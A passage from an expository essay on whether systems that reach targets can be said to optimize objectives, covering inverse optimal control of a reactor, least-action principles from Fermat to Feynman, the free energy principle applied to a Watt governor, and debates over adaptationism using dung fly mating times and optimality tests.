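In the 1960s, control engineers were already asking about objectives fitted to behaviour. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, assumed that a given policy was optimal, looked for the criteria that would make it so, and solved some simple cases. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear controller is optimal.

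Imagine a chemical reactor that heats up faster the hotter it gets. Let x be its temperature in degrees above the desired level, and let u be the effect of the controller, which is negative when it cools. In suitable units, the temperature changes at the rate

x′ = x + u.

A linear controller sets u = −kx, so it cools in proportion to the excess heat. The deviation x then changes at the rate (1 − k)x and shrinks to zero if the gain k is greater than 1.

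An engineer would normally want to keep both the deviation and the control effort small. The usual cost is qx² + u², added up over time, where the weight q says how much deviations matter compared with effort. If the reactor starts one degree too hot, the total squared deviation is 1/(2(k − 1)) and the total squared effort is k²/(2(k − 1)), so the total cost is

(q + k²) / (2(k − 1)).

To find the best gain, we set the derivative with respect to k to zero, which gives q = k(k − 2). No other stabilizing controller, linear or not, does better at that weight, which is a standard result in control theory. We can therefore work backwards from any gain to the weight that would make it optimal.

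| Gain k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | Matching weight q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

A gain of 3 is optimal for someone who weights squared deviations three times as heavily as squared effort. A gain of 1.5 also brings the reactor back to the right temperature, but its matching weight is negative, which would reward deviation, so it isn't optimal for any weight of zero or more. A gain of 3 takes exactly the same effort as 1.5 and leaves only a quarter of the squared deviation, while a gain of 2 reduces both effort and deviation. Choosing 1.5 is the same kind of mistake as the hospital administrator made when he could have saved more lives for less money.

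The formula therefore excludes every gain between 1 and 2, although controllers with these gains all work. The controller with a gain of 1.5 clearly steers the reactor toward the desired temperature, though inefficiently, so a system can have a target without minimizing an objective of this form. The restriction tests how well the controller balances deviation against effort, not whether it has a target.

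Every gain becomes optimal again if we allow the cost (u + kx)². Like the indicator function, this cost is zero when the controller follows its own rule and positive otherwise. With k = 0.5, the reactor overheats without limit, yet the controller's cost stays at zero. Multiplied out, the cost is u² + 2kxu + k²x². The middle term makes the penalty for cooling depend on the temperature, and the original question had content because it excluded that term.

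Kalman's general answer uses a quantity called the return difference. Suppose we cut the feedback loop and feed in a steadily oscillating signal of size 1. The return difference is that signal minus what comes back after it passes through the rest of the loop. Kalman proved that a stable linear controller is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency.

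For the reactor, the square of that size at frequency ω is

(ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1).

This is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when k is at least 2, which agrees with the table. For a gain of 1.5, the return difference falls to 0.5 for very slow signals. Kalman pointed out that his condition connects optimality with an older reason for using feedback, to reduce the effect of variations in a system's components. An engineer can therefore check the condition by measuring how the loop responds, without first asking what the controller is for.

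This condition applies to linear controllers, but engineers also used inverse methods on nonlinear problems. In *On the Optimal Angular Velocity Control of Asymmetrical Space Vehicles*, Debs and Athans (1968) used the inverse problem to derive both linear and nonlinear rules for calculating the torques needed to stop a spacecraft from spinning from its angular momenta. Working backwards is practical in such cases because an engineer can start with a rule that is simple enough to build and then ask whether the objective it minimizes is reasonable.

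## Light rays, thrown balls and least-action principles in physics

In 1662, the mathematician Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. Glick's *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* explains this with a comparison from the physicist Richard Feynman. Lifeguards run faster than they swim, so their quickest route to someone in trouble usually bends at the water's edge and covers more distance on sand than a straight line would. Light is slower in water than in air, so its fastest path also bends at the surface.

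We can work out how much it bends. Let the ray make an angle α with the vertical in air and β in water, and let v₁ and v₂ be its speeds in air and water. If we move the crossing point a tiny distance d along the surface, one leg gets longer by d sin α and the other gets shorter by d sin β. At the fastest crossing point these two effects on the travel time must cancel, since otherwise moving the point one way or the other would save time. Therefore

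sin α / v₁ = sin β / v₂,

which is Snell's law of refraction. Light is about 4/3 as fast in air as in water, so a ray that enters the water at 45° continues at 32°.

### A ball that rises five metres

The principle of least action does for moving bodies what Fermat's principle does for light. In the modern version, which William Rowan Hamilton introduced, the action S of a path is the kinetic energy T minus the potential energy V, added up over time:

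S = ∫ (T − V) dt.

Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later, with gravitational acceleration rounded to 10 metres per second squared. We can compare the real flight with imaginary ones that start and end at the same places and times but reach a different height.

| Greatest height | Kinetic energy over the flight | Potential energy over the flight | Action |
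|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (never leaves the hand) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 m | 21.3 | 53.3 | −32.0 |
| **5 m** | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 6 m | 48.0 | 80.0 | −32.0 |
| 10 m | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

The figures are in joule-seconds. A higher flight gives the ball more potential energy, which lowers the action, but the ball must also move faster to be back in two seconds, which raises the action. The action is lowest for a height of 5 metres, which is how high a real ball rises.

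The table covers only one family of flights, but the result holds for all of them. We can describe any other path as the real one plus a deviation η(t) that is zero at the throw and at the catch. Because the real ball obeys Newton's second law, the terms proportional to η cancel, and the action increases by

½ ∫ (η′)² dt,

where η′ is the speed of the deviation. This is never negative, so no other path has a lower action. The argument also works backwards. If we require the terms proportional to η to cancel for every possible deviation, we get Newton's law.

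### Stationary, but not always least

Despite its name, the principle of least action requires only that the action be stationary, meaning that a tiny change in the path does not change the action at first order. Height in a landscape is stationary at the bottom of a valley, but also at a hilltop and at a saddle point, such as a mountain pass, which is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in another.

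A weight on a spring shows how a minimum turns into a saddle point. Let m be its mass and ω its natural frequency, so that a full swing takes 2π/ω. Suppose we follow it for a time τ and compare the real motion with one that has an added wobble ε sin(nπt/τ), where n is any whole number from 1 upwards. The action changes by

(mε²τ/4) × (n²π²/τ² − ω²).

If τ is less than π/ω, half a swing, the bracket is positive for every n. Any deviation is a sum of such wobbles, and their contributions add, so the real motion has the least action. If τ is longer than half a swing, the slowest wobble lowers the action while fast ones still raise it, so the real motion is a saddle point. *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (2021) gives an elementary proof of this condition, which Gray and Taylor analysed in detail in 2007.

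*The Least-Action Principle* explains the change with a parallel from geometry. A meridian is the shortest route from the North Pole to any point it reaches before the South Pole, where all the meridians meet. A route that continues along the meridian past the South Pole still curves no more than it has to, but a small shift to one side would shorten it. Similarly, weights that leave the same point at different speeds all meet again after half a swing. According to *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022), the action of a system without friction is generally a minimum before the first such meeting and a saddle point after it. Balls thrown upward from the same place at different speeds never meet again in the air, so their action stays a minimum however long they fly.

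Light can even take the slowest of the paths being compared. In a circular room 10 metres across with a mirrored wall, a lamp stands at one end of a diameter and an observer at the other. A path from the lamp to the observer that bounces once off the wall, halfway between them, is 14.1 metres long. A bounce closer to either of them gives a shorter path, down to a limit of 10 metres. But light reflects only where it meets and leaves the wall at equal angles, which happens only at the halfway point, so it takes the longest of these paths. The path is the longest only among those made of two straight legs, since a path that wiggled would be longer still.

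### The expense of nature

Many early writers took these principles as signs of purpose. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought Fermat's explanation of refraction was better than René Descartes's, which used colliding balls. Leibniz held that natural changes are the "most determined", which could mean a minimum or a maximum, so the circular room would not have contradicted his view.

The French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis went further in 1744, claiming that the Creator had made nature thrifty with action, by which he meant mass times speed times distance, added up along the path. He called this "the true expense of Nature". Leonhard Euler reached an equivalent principle independently and supported Maupertuis for about a decade. Terekhovich, a philosopher of physics, traces the founders' confidence in a thrifty nature to their belief in God's perfection.

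Maupertuis had a particular reason for replacing time. He accepted Isaac Newton's view that light is faster in water than in air, and on that view Fermat's principle makes the ray bend the wrong way. If nature saves speed times distance instead, the condition at the surface becomes

v₁ sin α = v₂ sin β.

Under Maupertuis's principle, a ray that entered water at 45° would also continue at 32° if light were 4/3 as fast in water as in air. Fermat and Maupertuis predicted the same ray, although they disagreed about which quantity nature minimizes and whether light is faster in water or in air. The angle alone could not show which quantity nature minimizes, or whether it minimizes any.

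Veldman's *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (2023) describes how action stopped making sense as an expense once Maupertuis and Euler worked out the mathematics. Spending nothing differs from spending something, and paying differs from being paid, but Euler himself noticed that the sign of the action makes no difference and that its value includes an arbitrary constant. Since distance is speed times time, the action also equals mass times speed squared, added up over time. Leibniz had held that nature conserves the total of mass times speed squared, so Patrick d'Arcy could ask whether nature was minimizing action or conserving it. Jean d'Alembert objected that people can combine space and time in as many ways as they like and call any of the results action.

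Maupertuis also wanted his principle to cover everything. But a balanced lever does not move, so its action is zero wherever the pivot is, and in a collision the unknowns are the final speeds rather than the path. So he wrote a separate principle for each case, each minimizing a different quantity. Euler tried to prove that the principle for bodies at rest was equivalent to the original. He assumed that nature intends to be sparing, yet concluded that it minimizes a constant minus the action, which means maximizing the action. Euler replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself".

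D'Alembert and d'Arcy also pointed out that light reflected in a concave mirror can take a path of maximal action. Veldman does not think this objection was fatal by itself, because a defender could say that nature chooses a minimum whenever the situation allows one. Such repairs ruined the theory because they undermined its other claims. A principle of thrift that allows maxima and applies to a different quantity in each new problem excludes very little. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who gave the principle a general form, regarded it as a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

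### Does every law of motion make something stationary?

Lagrange's remark raises the mathematical question of whether we can find, for any law of motion, an action that the law makes stationary. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) traces the general question to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887. Helmholtz found a test, now called the Helmholtz conditions, that depends on a kind of symmetry.

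The symmetry arises because the equations of motion all come from one function, the action. If we record a body's position at every tick of a clock, the action is a function of all these positions, and the law of motion for tick 5 is that the action's slope with respect to the position at tick 5 is zero. For any smooth function of several variables, the slope with respect to one variable changes with a second variable at the same rate as the slope with respect to the second changes with the first. So the equation for tick 5 must depend on the position at tick 6 in the same way that the equation for tick 6 depends on the position at tick 5.

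Friction breaks this symmetry. A spring with friction obeys

mx″ + cx′ + kx = 0,

where k is the stiffness of the spring and c is the strength of the friction. The acceleration x″ at tick 5 depends on the positions at ticks 4 and 6 with the same sign, so it passes the test. The velocity x′ is the position at tick 6 minus the position at tick 4, divided by the time between them. A larger position at tick 6 therefore raises the velocity at tick 5, while a larger position at tick 5 lowers the velocity at tick 6. The two effects are opposite, so the equation fails unless c is zero.

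But it fails only in this form. Multiplying the whole equation by exp(ct/m), which is never zero, changes none of its solutions, and the new equation passes. It comes from the action

∫ exp(ct/m) × (½m(x′)² − ½kx²) dt.

This is the ordinary action of a spring without friction, except that later moments count for more. If c/m is 1 per second, each second counts about 2.7 times as much as the one before, the reverse of the discounting used in reinforcement learning. The formula also describes a frictionless spring whose mass and stiffness both grow exponentially. The motion gives us no reason to prefer either description to simply saying that the spring has friction.

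A factor of this kind is called a multiplier. For a single coordinate, we can always find one, at least over a limited range of motion, which Nikolai Sonin had worked out in 1886, a year before Helmholtz. Discovering that such a law makes some action stationary therefore tells us nothing about it. With two coordinates the question becomes harder, because the multiplier is a table of factors that can mix the two equations. Jesse Douglas solved this case completely in 1941 and found pairs of equations that no multiplier can rescue. One such pair is

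x″ = x² + y² and y″ = x.

The Helmholtz conditions require every entry in the multiplier for this pair to be zero, which would destroy the equations instead of rewriting them.

Even these equations get an action principle if we may add new variables. In 1931 Harry Bateman took the spring with friction and added a dummy variable y that describes nothing in the original system. The action is

∫ y × (mx″ + cx′ + kx) dt.

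If this action is stationary under every small change in y, the bracket must be zero at every moment, which is the law we started with. Small changes in x give a second law, my″ − cy′ + ky = 0, for an imaginary spring whose motion grows over time. *Analytic representation of discrete and continuous mechanical systems* (2018) explains that the second spring absorbs all the energy the first one loses, so together they form a closed system.

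The device works for every equation because we can put any equation in the bracket, which is also why it is empty. The action contains the law of motion already written out, just as the twitching robot's indicator function contained its policy, and it equals zero for every motion that obeys the law.

We can get a true minimum just as easily by squaring the bracket and leaving out y. The result is zero when the body obeys the law and positive when it does not, like the function (u + kx)² that made every feedback controller optimal. Whether every law of motion optimizes something therefore depends on what may appear in the action. Some laws have no action if we allow only the original positions, their velocities and the time, but every law has one if we also allow accelerations or dummy variables.

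The thrown ball's action is much more informative than Bateman's. Physicists use the same formula, kinetic minus potential energy, for pendulums and planets, rather than inventing a new quantity for each flight. Someone who knows the potential energy can use that formula to calculate motions that nobody has observed.

### Is the ball aiming at anything?

The least-action principle has content when applied to a thrown ball, but that does not show that the ball has a goal. Newton's law predicts the same flight by giving the ball's acceleration from the current forces on it, without reference to where it will land. In 1968, the physicists Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam concluded that choosing between the two formulations is a matter of convenience.

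The way physicists use the principle also counts against the ball having a goal. In the table above, we assumed that the ball would be back in the hand after two seconds and then asked how it got there. Glick points out that both end points are premises of such an explanation, so nothing makes the final one special. If the thrower had thrown the ball harder, we would have assumed a later catch and found that the new flight also made the action stationary. Treating the landing point as the ball's target would mean choosing the target after seeing the flight. A gust of wind would change where the ball lands, and the ball would not correct its course.

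The only remaining candidate for a goal is a stationary action over the whole flight. Glick notes that this would be an unusual goal, because it is a feature of the ball's entire history and not a state the ball reaches later. It is also hard to see why a stationary action would be best in any sense, since a stationary value can be a saddle point.

Quantum mechanics offers an explanation of why the action matters. Feynman's path-integral method finds the probability that a particle gets from one place to another by adding up a contribution from every path. We can picture each contribution as a clock hand turned through an angle equal to the action divided by the reduced Planck constant ħ, which is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The hands point in all directions and cancel where the action varies from one path to the next, but neighbouring hands point the same way and add up where the action is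 stationary. For the 1 kg ball, raising the top of the real flight by about a two-hundredth of the width of a proton turns the hand by a radian, so the contributions cancel except for those from paths extremely close to the real one.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that this explanation completely defeats the teleological reading. Glick has several objections:

- The cancellation is perfect only if ħ is zero, and it is not.
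- The two theories agree about large objects, but agreement by itself does not settle which of them explains the other.
- The paths run through an abstract space of possible arrangements, so it is only a metaphor to say that they interfere like ripples on a pond.

Glick is right that the path integral does not supply an ordinary causal mechanism. But it does explain why the path taken can be a saddle point of the action as well as a minimum, which the idea that nature economizes cannot explain. The phases of neighboring paths line up wherever the action is stationary, whether or not it is at a minimum.

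Glick proposes that the least-action principle constrains which laws of motion are possible, much as the conservation of energy does. Such a constraint can explain a ball's motion without being a cause or a goal. The evidence for this view is the principle's resilience, meaning that it would still hold if the laws of motion were different. The principle survived the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity, which Max Planck considered its most brilliant achievement. Its survival would mean little if physicists could always make it hold by adding a dummy variable, but relativity needed none, and Planck stressed that the action has the same value for all observers.

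Terekhovich takes the alternative paths more literally. On this view, a system moves along all its possible histories at once, in a realm of possibility, and its actual motion results from them. This would answer Feynman's question of how light could "smell the nearby paths", but it requires treating unrealized possibilities as part of nature, and it still does not give the ball a goal.

### The free energy principle and a steam-engine governor

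Since the 2000s the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed the free energy principle, which is meant to apply much more widely. It began as a theory of the brain, but *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) states it for any "thing" that settles into a steady state while exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings. We can construe any such thing as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference, which means updating beliefs based on evidence.

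The principle requires a boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket. A boundary is a Markov blanket if, once we know its state, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. We can then read the inside as holding a guess about the outside. Variational free energy measures how badly that guess fits the state of the boundary. We calculate it using a generative model, which specifies how hidden causes produce observations. Free energy is never lower than the surprisal of the observations, which is minus the logarithm of their probability. A system can reduce free energy by improving its guess or by acting so that its observations become less surprising. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the theory even to product design.

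The claim that the brain minimizes free energy covers so much that critics suspect it has very little content. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) tested the claim on the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had made the governor famous in the 1990s as an example of control without computing or internal representation.

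Baltieri and colleagues nevertheless wrote a generative model for it. In the model, the governor observes the angle ψ of its arms, which is a hidden state plus noise, and expects the hidden state to return to a preferred angle ψ₀ at a rate α. If μ is its estimate of the hidden state and μ′ the estimated rate of change, then apart from a constant the free energy is

F = ½[p(ψ − μ)² + q(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²].

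The weights p and q represent how reliable the observations and the expectations are. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Assume that α is very large. The estimate μ then settles at ψ₀ almost immediately, whatever the arms are doing.
2. The only way left to reduce F is to act so that the arm angle moves toward ψ₀.
3. Set p equal to a constant of the engine divided by the flywheel's moment of inertia, and choose the remaining constants to match as well.

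The engine's speed then changes at a rate proportional to −(ψ − ψ₀), with the correct constant. This is the standard equation for how the engine's speed responds to the arms near its working speed. The formal description now assigns the governor beliefs, observations and preferences.

Baltieri and colleagues hold that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the model's noise terms and large α belong to the observer's description. They also note that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The preferred angle was the angle at which the machine settles, and they chose the constants to reproduce an equation that engineers had known since the nineteenth century. They worry that virtually any system can be described this way, in which case the description explains little about minds.

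The principle's supporters concede much of this. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call it "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action, which we can't use to learn how to throw a ball but can use to simulate a particular throw once we fill in the details. On their account, we can refute a specific generative model of a specific creature, but not the principle itself.

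The comparison is only partly fair. The action of a thrown ball uses a potential energy that we can measure separately, whereas the constants in the governor's model came from the behaviour it was meant to explain. The comparison would be fairer for a generative model that predicted an animal's behaviour in a new situation.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) similarly distinguishes being a model from having one. An observer can treat the governor as being a model of its environment. We should say that a system has a model only if this leads to predictions we would not have made otherwise. Brains may well meet this condition, but the evidence that they have models would then come from those predictions, not from the free energy principle.

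### Drawing the boundary first

The triviality charge also applies to the boundary, since almost anything can have a Markov blanket if an observer may draw the boundary anywhere. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds boundaries in data rather than assuming them. It labels each element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment, lets the labels change over time, and favours divisions that make the overall behaviour simple. In small simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a cell. The preference for simplicity restricts the choice of boundary, much as Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal shorten the description of what a system does restricts the choice of goal.

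Another approach is to choose a natural boundary and check whether it is a Markov blanket. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, did this with simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for fuel and die. The spots look a little like living cells, but two fairly simple equations determine everything they do. Pearson used about 96,000 snapshots of individual spots to measure how well the concentration inside a spot predicts the concentration just outside it. If the boundary were a blanket, knowing the inside concentration would not improve the prediction once we knew the boundary's state.

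| What we already know | Remaining dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations on the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flow makes the dependence between the two sides stronger, because the flow depends on the difference between them, and if we know that difference, learning about one side tells us about the other. A thicker boundary screens the two sides from each other much better. Once Pearson accounted for a surrounding band about as wide as the spot's radius, at most 0.005 nats of dependence remained between the spot and the region beyond the band. But similar bands also worked around disks where there was no spot. The screening occurs because chemicals spread only gradually, and it does not distinguish the spots from the empty space between them.

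Pearson then calculated a variational free energy for the spots anyway. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as one might expect of an organism with a life cycle. A much simpler measure, how far a spot's profile departs from the average, followed almost the same curve. The simulation's equations contain no beliefs, and Pearson notes that the free energy would be the same whether or not the spots inferred anything. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses a different model to make the same point, that surprisal can equal an optimized free energy in a system that performs no inference.

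Supporters can reply to the boundary test that Pearson looked at single moments, while Beck and Ramstead define a blanket by the whole history of a boundary. They say that systems with such a blanket often lack one at any given moment, so the spots might pass a test based on histories. But the condition on histories holds whenever the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary and are subject to independent noise, so a patch of the chemical field with no spot in it could also pass. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates a possible division of a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else". *A Matter of Time* (2026) accordingly reverses the usual order of explanation. It starts from how an organism's processes maintain one another, and uses Markov blankets only afterwards, to describe a system that already counts as an agent on other grounds.

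## Dung flies, church spandrels and adaptive explanation in biology

Physicists gave up the idea that nature is thrifty, but biologists have a better reason to talk about optimization. If some variants of an inherited trait lead to more offspring than others, natural selection will tend to make those variants common. This can lead biologists to ask what each feature of an organism is for, and to assume that it does the job about as well as possible.

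Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked this habit with an example from architecture. The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring water in the narrow space below him. Putting a dome on rounded arches always creates spandrels, and the artists made good use of them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spandrels to hold them.

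Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake by dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best design for some purpose. They said that when a trait looked imperfect, biologists called it a compromise that improved the organism as a whole. Critics often call such explanations just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features.

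### One story after another

In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs while the real males were away. He did this once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, less often, their own mates. By the third time, they attacked the model much less and their mates hardly at all. Barash argued that the attacks declined because a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might instead have recognized the model from earlier visits. Barash could have tested this by showing the model to a male for the first time after the eggs had appeared.

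When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates at any stage. They suggested that females might be scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. They concluded that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it "cannot fail in careful study".

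These explanations use post-hoc targets. If males attack their mates, the target is to avoid raising another male's young, and if they don't, it is to keep a partner who would be hard to replace. Either explanation could still be wrong. For example, the philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that fingerprint ridges protect the openings of the sweat glands in the valleys between them, and Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges. But after any number of such failures, one can still claim that every trait has some adaptive explanation, just as one can find a utility function to fit any policy of the twitching robot.

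Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider other kinds of explanation as well:

| Alternative | Example |
|---|---|
| Genetic drift, or chance changes in how common a gene is | A population can lose a useful mutation before it spreads |
| Correlated growth | *Tyrannosaurus* may have had tiny front legs because its head and hind legs grew larger |
| Inherited constraints | Humans walk upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs |
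| Several equally good solutions | Snails on windy Bahamian coasts develop thick, white, squat shells in 12 different ways |
| Growth that responds to surroundings | Genetically identical parts of a coral colony take different shapes in different currents |
| By-products that later become useful | Blushing may attract mates, but that would not explain why blood is red |

A new mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of becoming established. Drift therefore eliminates a mutation with a 1% advantage about 98 times in 100, so biologists cannot assume that a useful variant will spread whenever it arises.

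### How long should a dung fly mate?

The biologist Geoff Parker's work on yellow dung flies shows how an adaptive explanation can avoid these problems. Males gather around fresh cow dung, where females come to lay eggs. Most females have already mated, but a new male's sperm displaces much of the sperm they have stored, so the last male fertilizes about 80% of the eggs on average. A male fertilizes more eggs by mating for longer, but each extra minute adds fewer than the one before and delays his search for the next female.

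Let p(t) be the share of a female's eggs that a male fertilizes by mating for t minutes, and let T be the time he spends finding her and guarding her while she lays. If he repeats this cycle, he fertilizes

p(t) / (T + t)

clutches of eggs per minute. To find the best mating time, we set the derivative to zero, which gives

p′(t) = p(t) / (T + t).

The left side is what he gains from one more minute with this female, and the right side is his average gain per minute over the whole cycle. He should leave when the next minute would bring him less than the average, a result known as the marginal value theorem.

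We can also find the best mating time on a graph of p(t) against t. From the point T minutes to the left of zero on the horizontal axis, we draw a line that just touches the curve. The slope of this line is the male's rate of gain if he mates for the time at which it touches. No steeper line from that point reaches the curve, so no other mating time gives a higher rate.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose p(t) = 1 − exp(−0.05t) and T is 150 minutes.

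| Minutes mating | Share of eggs | Length of cycle in minutes | Clutches per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 170 | 3.72 |
| 40 | 86% | 190 | 4.55 |
| **48** | 91% | 198 | 4.59 |
| 60 | 95% | 210 | 4.52 |
| 90 | 99% | 240 | 4.12 |

The best time is about 48 minutes. If finding and guarding a female took 300 minutes instead, the best time would rise to about 59, because a male should stay longer when the next female is harder to find.

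Parker found the shape of the curve for real flies by interrupting matings, and he estimated the searching and guarding times in the field. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that the model predicted 42 minutes, a figure textbooks often give as 41. The flies actually mate for about 36 minutes.

Someone who already knows that the answer is 36 minutes can make the model produce it only by changing the curve or the search time, and other researchers can remeasure both. The fact that these inputs can be measured independently of the answer matters more than whether Parker made the prediction before he timed the flies. The six-minute gap may also matter little to the flies. In the invented example, a male who stops six minutes too early loses only about 0.5% of his rate of gain, so selection against doing so would be weak.

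The model also helps to explain why small males mate for longer than large ones. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and keep a female. An early version assumed that new sperm directly pushes old sperm out of the female's storage organs. It fitted most males, but for very small ones it predicted much longer matings than researchers observed. Studies of tissue and of sperm labelled with isotopes then showed that the male's sperm first enters a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts transfer it to storage. A model that included this indirect route predicted mating times close to those observed for males of all natural sizes.

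Like the second bluebird story, this repair came after a failure, but the biologists had evidence for the indirect route that did not come from mating times.

Other models of the same behaviour can fail. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly* (1994) assumed that males maximize their reproductive success per day and accounted for their sperm reserves. It predicted that larger males should mate for longer, but they mate for less time.

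### What happens when a model fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spandrels paper as one important event in a much longer debate. Lewontin had criticized optimality models before 1979, and the biologist John Maynard Smith had defended them in 1978. Maynard Smith argued that such a model combines a general assumption that selection optimizes with specific hypotheses about the available options, what counts as success and how organisms inherit the trait. In his view, testing the model tests the specific hypotheses. If dung flies mate for 36 minutes instead of the predicted 42, biologists should conclude that they have missed some constraint or trade-off, not that selection fails to optimize.

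The obvious objection is that this makes the general assumption impossible to refute. Gould and Lewontin wrote that they would object less if biologists could at least reject an adaptive explanation after it failed a clear test. If biologists attribute every failure to a misunderstanding of the constraints, no animal can ever count as badly adapted.

Maynard Smith's defence is reasonable for a method of research. When a ball lands short, physicists look for air resistance rather than abandon the principle of least action. But if failures do not count against the general assumption, successes cannot support it. Parker's result supports a particular account of dung flies, but on Maynard Smith's view it is no evidence that organisms in general are optimal.

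Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, argued that the debate continues partly because people confuse different positions. A biologist can look for good design as a research method, or think that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain, without believing that selection is the main cause of most traits. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, similarly separates optimality models from adaptationism. When used in a strong sense, these models imply that selection was the only important influence on a trait. Potochnik argues that biologists seldom intend this and often claim only that a model correctly represents selection's role.

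### A proposal to count successes and failures

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, thought that biologists could test the general assumption too. They distinguished three claims about a trait, from weakest to strongest:

- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- Natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- Natural selection is enough to explain it, and the trait is the best of the available alternatives.

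They defined adaptationism as the view that the strongest claim is true of most traits above the molecular level. To test that claim for one trait, biologists build a model in which selection is the only influence, leaving out drift, mutation and everything else. They should accept the claim only if the model's numerical predictions match the data within statistical error and the model fits all individuals equally well.

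The second condition is needed because individuals can behave differently from the population average. Suppose the best strategy for a wasp is to dig its own nest 60% of the time and enter another wasp's nest 40% of the time. If 60% of the wasps always dig and the rest always enter, the population has the right average, but no wasp follows the best strategy.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that met their requirements for a test. One concerned digger wasps that choose between digging and entering. In New Hampshire, the mix of behaviours matched the model's prediction and did not differ significantly between individual wasps, but the researchers could not reconcile their model with data from Michigan. The other set concerned the proportion of sons and daughters produced by 12 strains of a parasitic wasp. The models predicted the right trends for most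 strains, but the predicted values were wrong and the models fitted some strains better than others. Selection therefore seemed important in these wasps but not sufficient. By this standard, Parker's comparison of 42 minutes with an average of 36 could establish at most that selection was an important cause.

They planned to collect 40 or 50 tests of this kind. If 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal, for example, they would accept adaptationism. They pointed out that critics of adaptationism need such tests too, because people can invent stories about drift or by-products as easily as stories about adaptation.

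Brandon and Rausher, in *Testing Adaptationism*, a 1996 comment reprinted in 2017, called both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". One of their objections concerns how far back a model should start. Suppose a population contains three variants of a trait, and the best one disappears by chance while still rare. Selection then makes the second best universal. A model that starts after the loss can explain this result by selection alone, but one that starts before it also needs drift. They proposed starting when all the relevant variants exist.

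In *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, Zhang (2022) points out that the tests would then cover very different periods. In 2003, researchers found that bacteria in a long-running experiment had evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, so a model of that trait would need to cover only a short time. A model of how the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, came to detect a narrow range of dim light would have to cover about 200 million years. It is unclear what we would learn by counting each as one result out of 50.

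Zhang also doubts that anyone could choose a fair sample of traits. Biologists have no complete list to draw from, and it is unclear whether the eyes of different species count as one trait or many. If they sample only traits that have been studied, the result will partly reflect what researchers found interesting. When Zhang wrote, 28 years after the proposal, nobody had carried it out.

### One genetic code in a million

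Biologists can compare a real trait with many alternatives instead of predicting the best one. They have done this with the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets, or codons, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". If a mutation or a reading error changes one letter, the protein may get the wrong amino acid, which probably does less harm if it is chemically similar to the right one.

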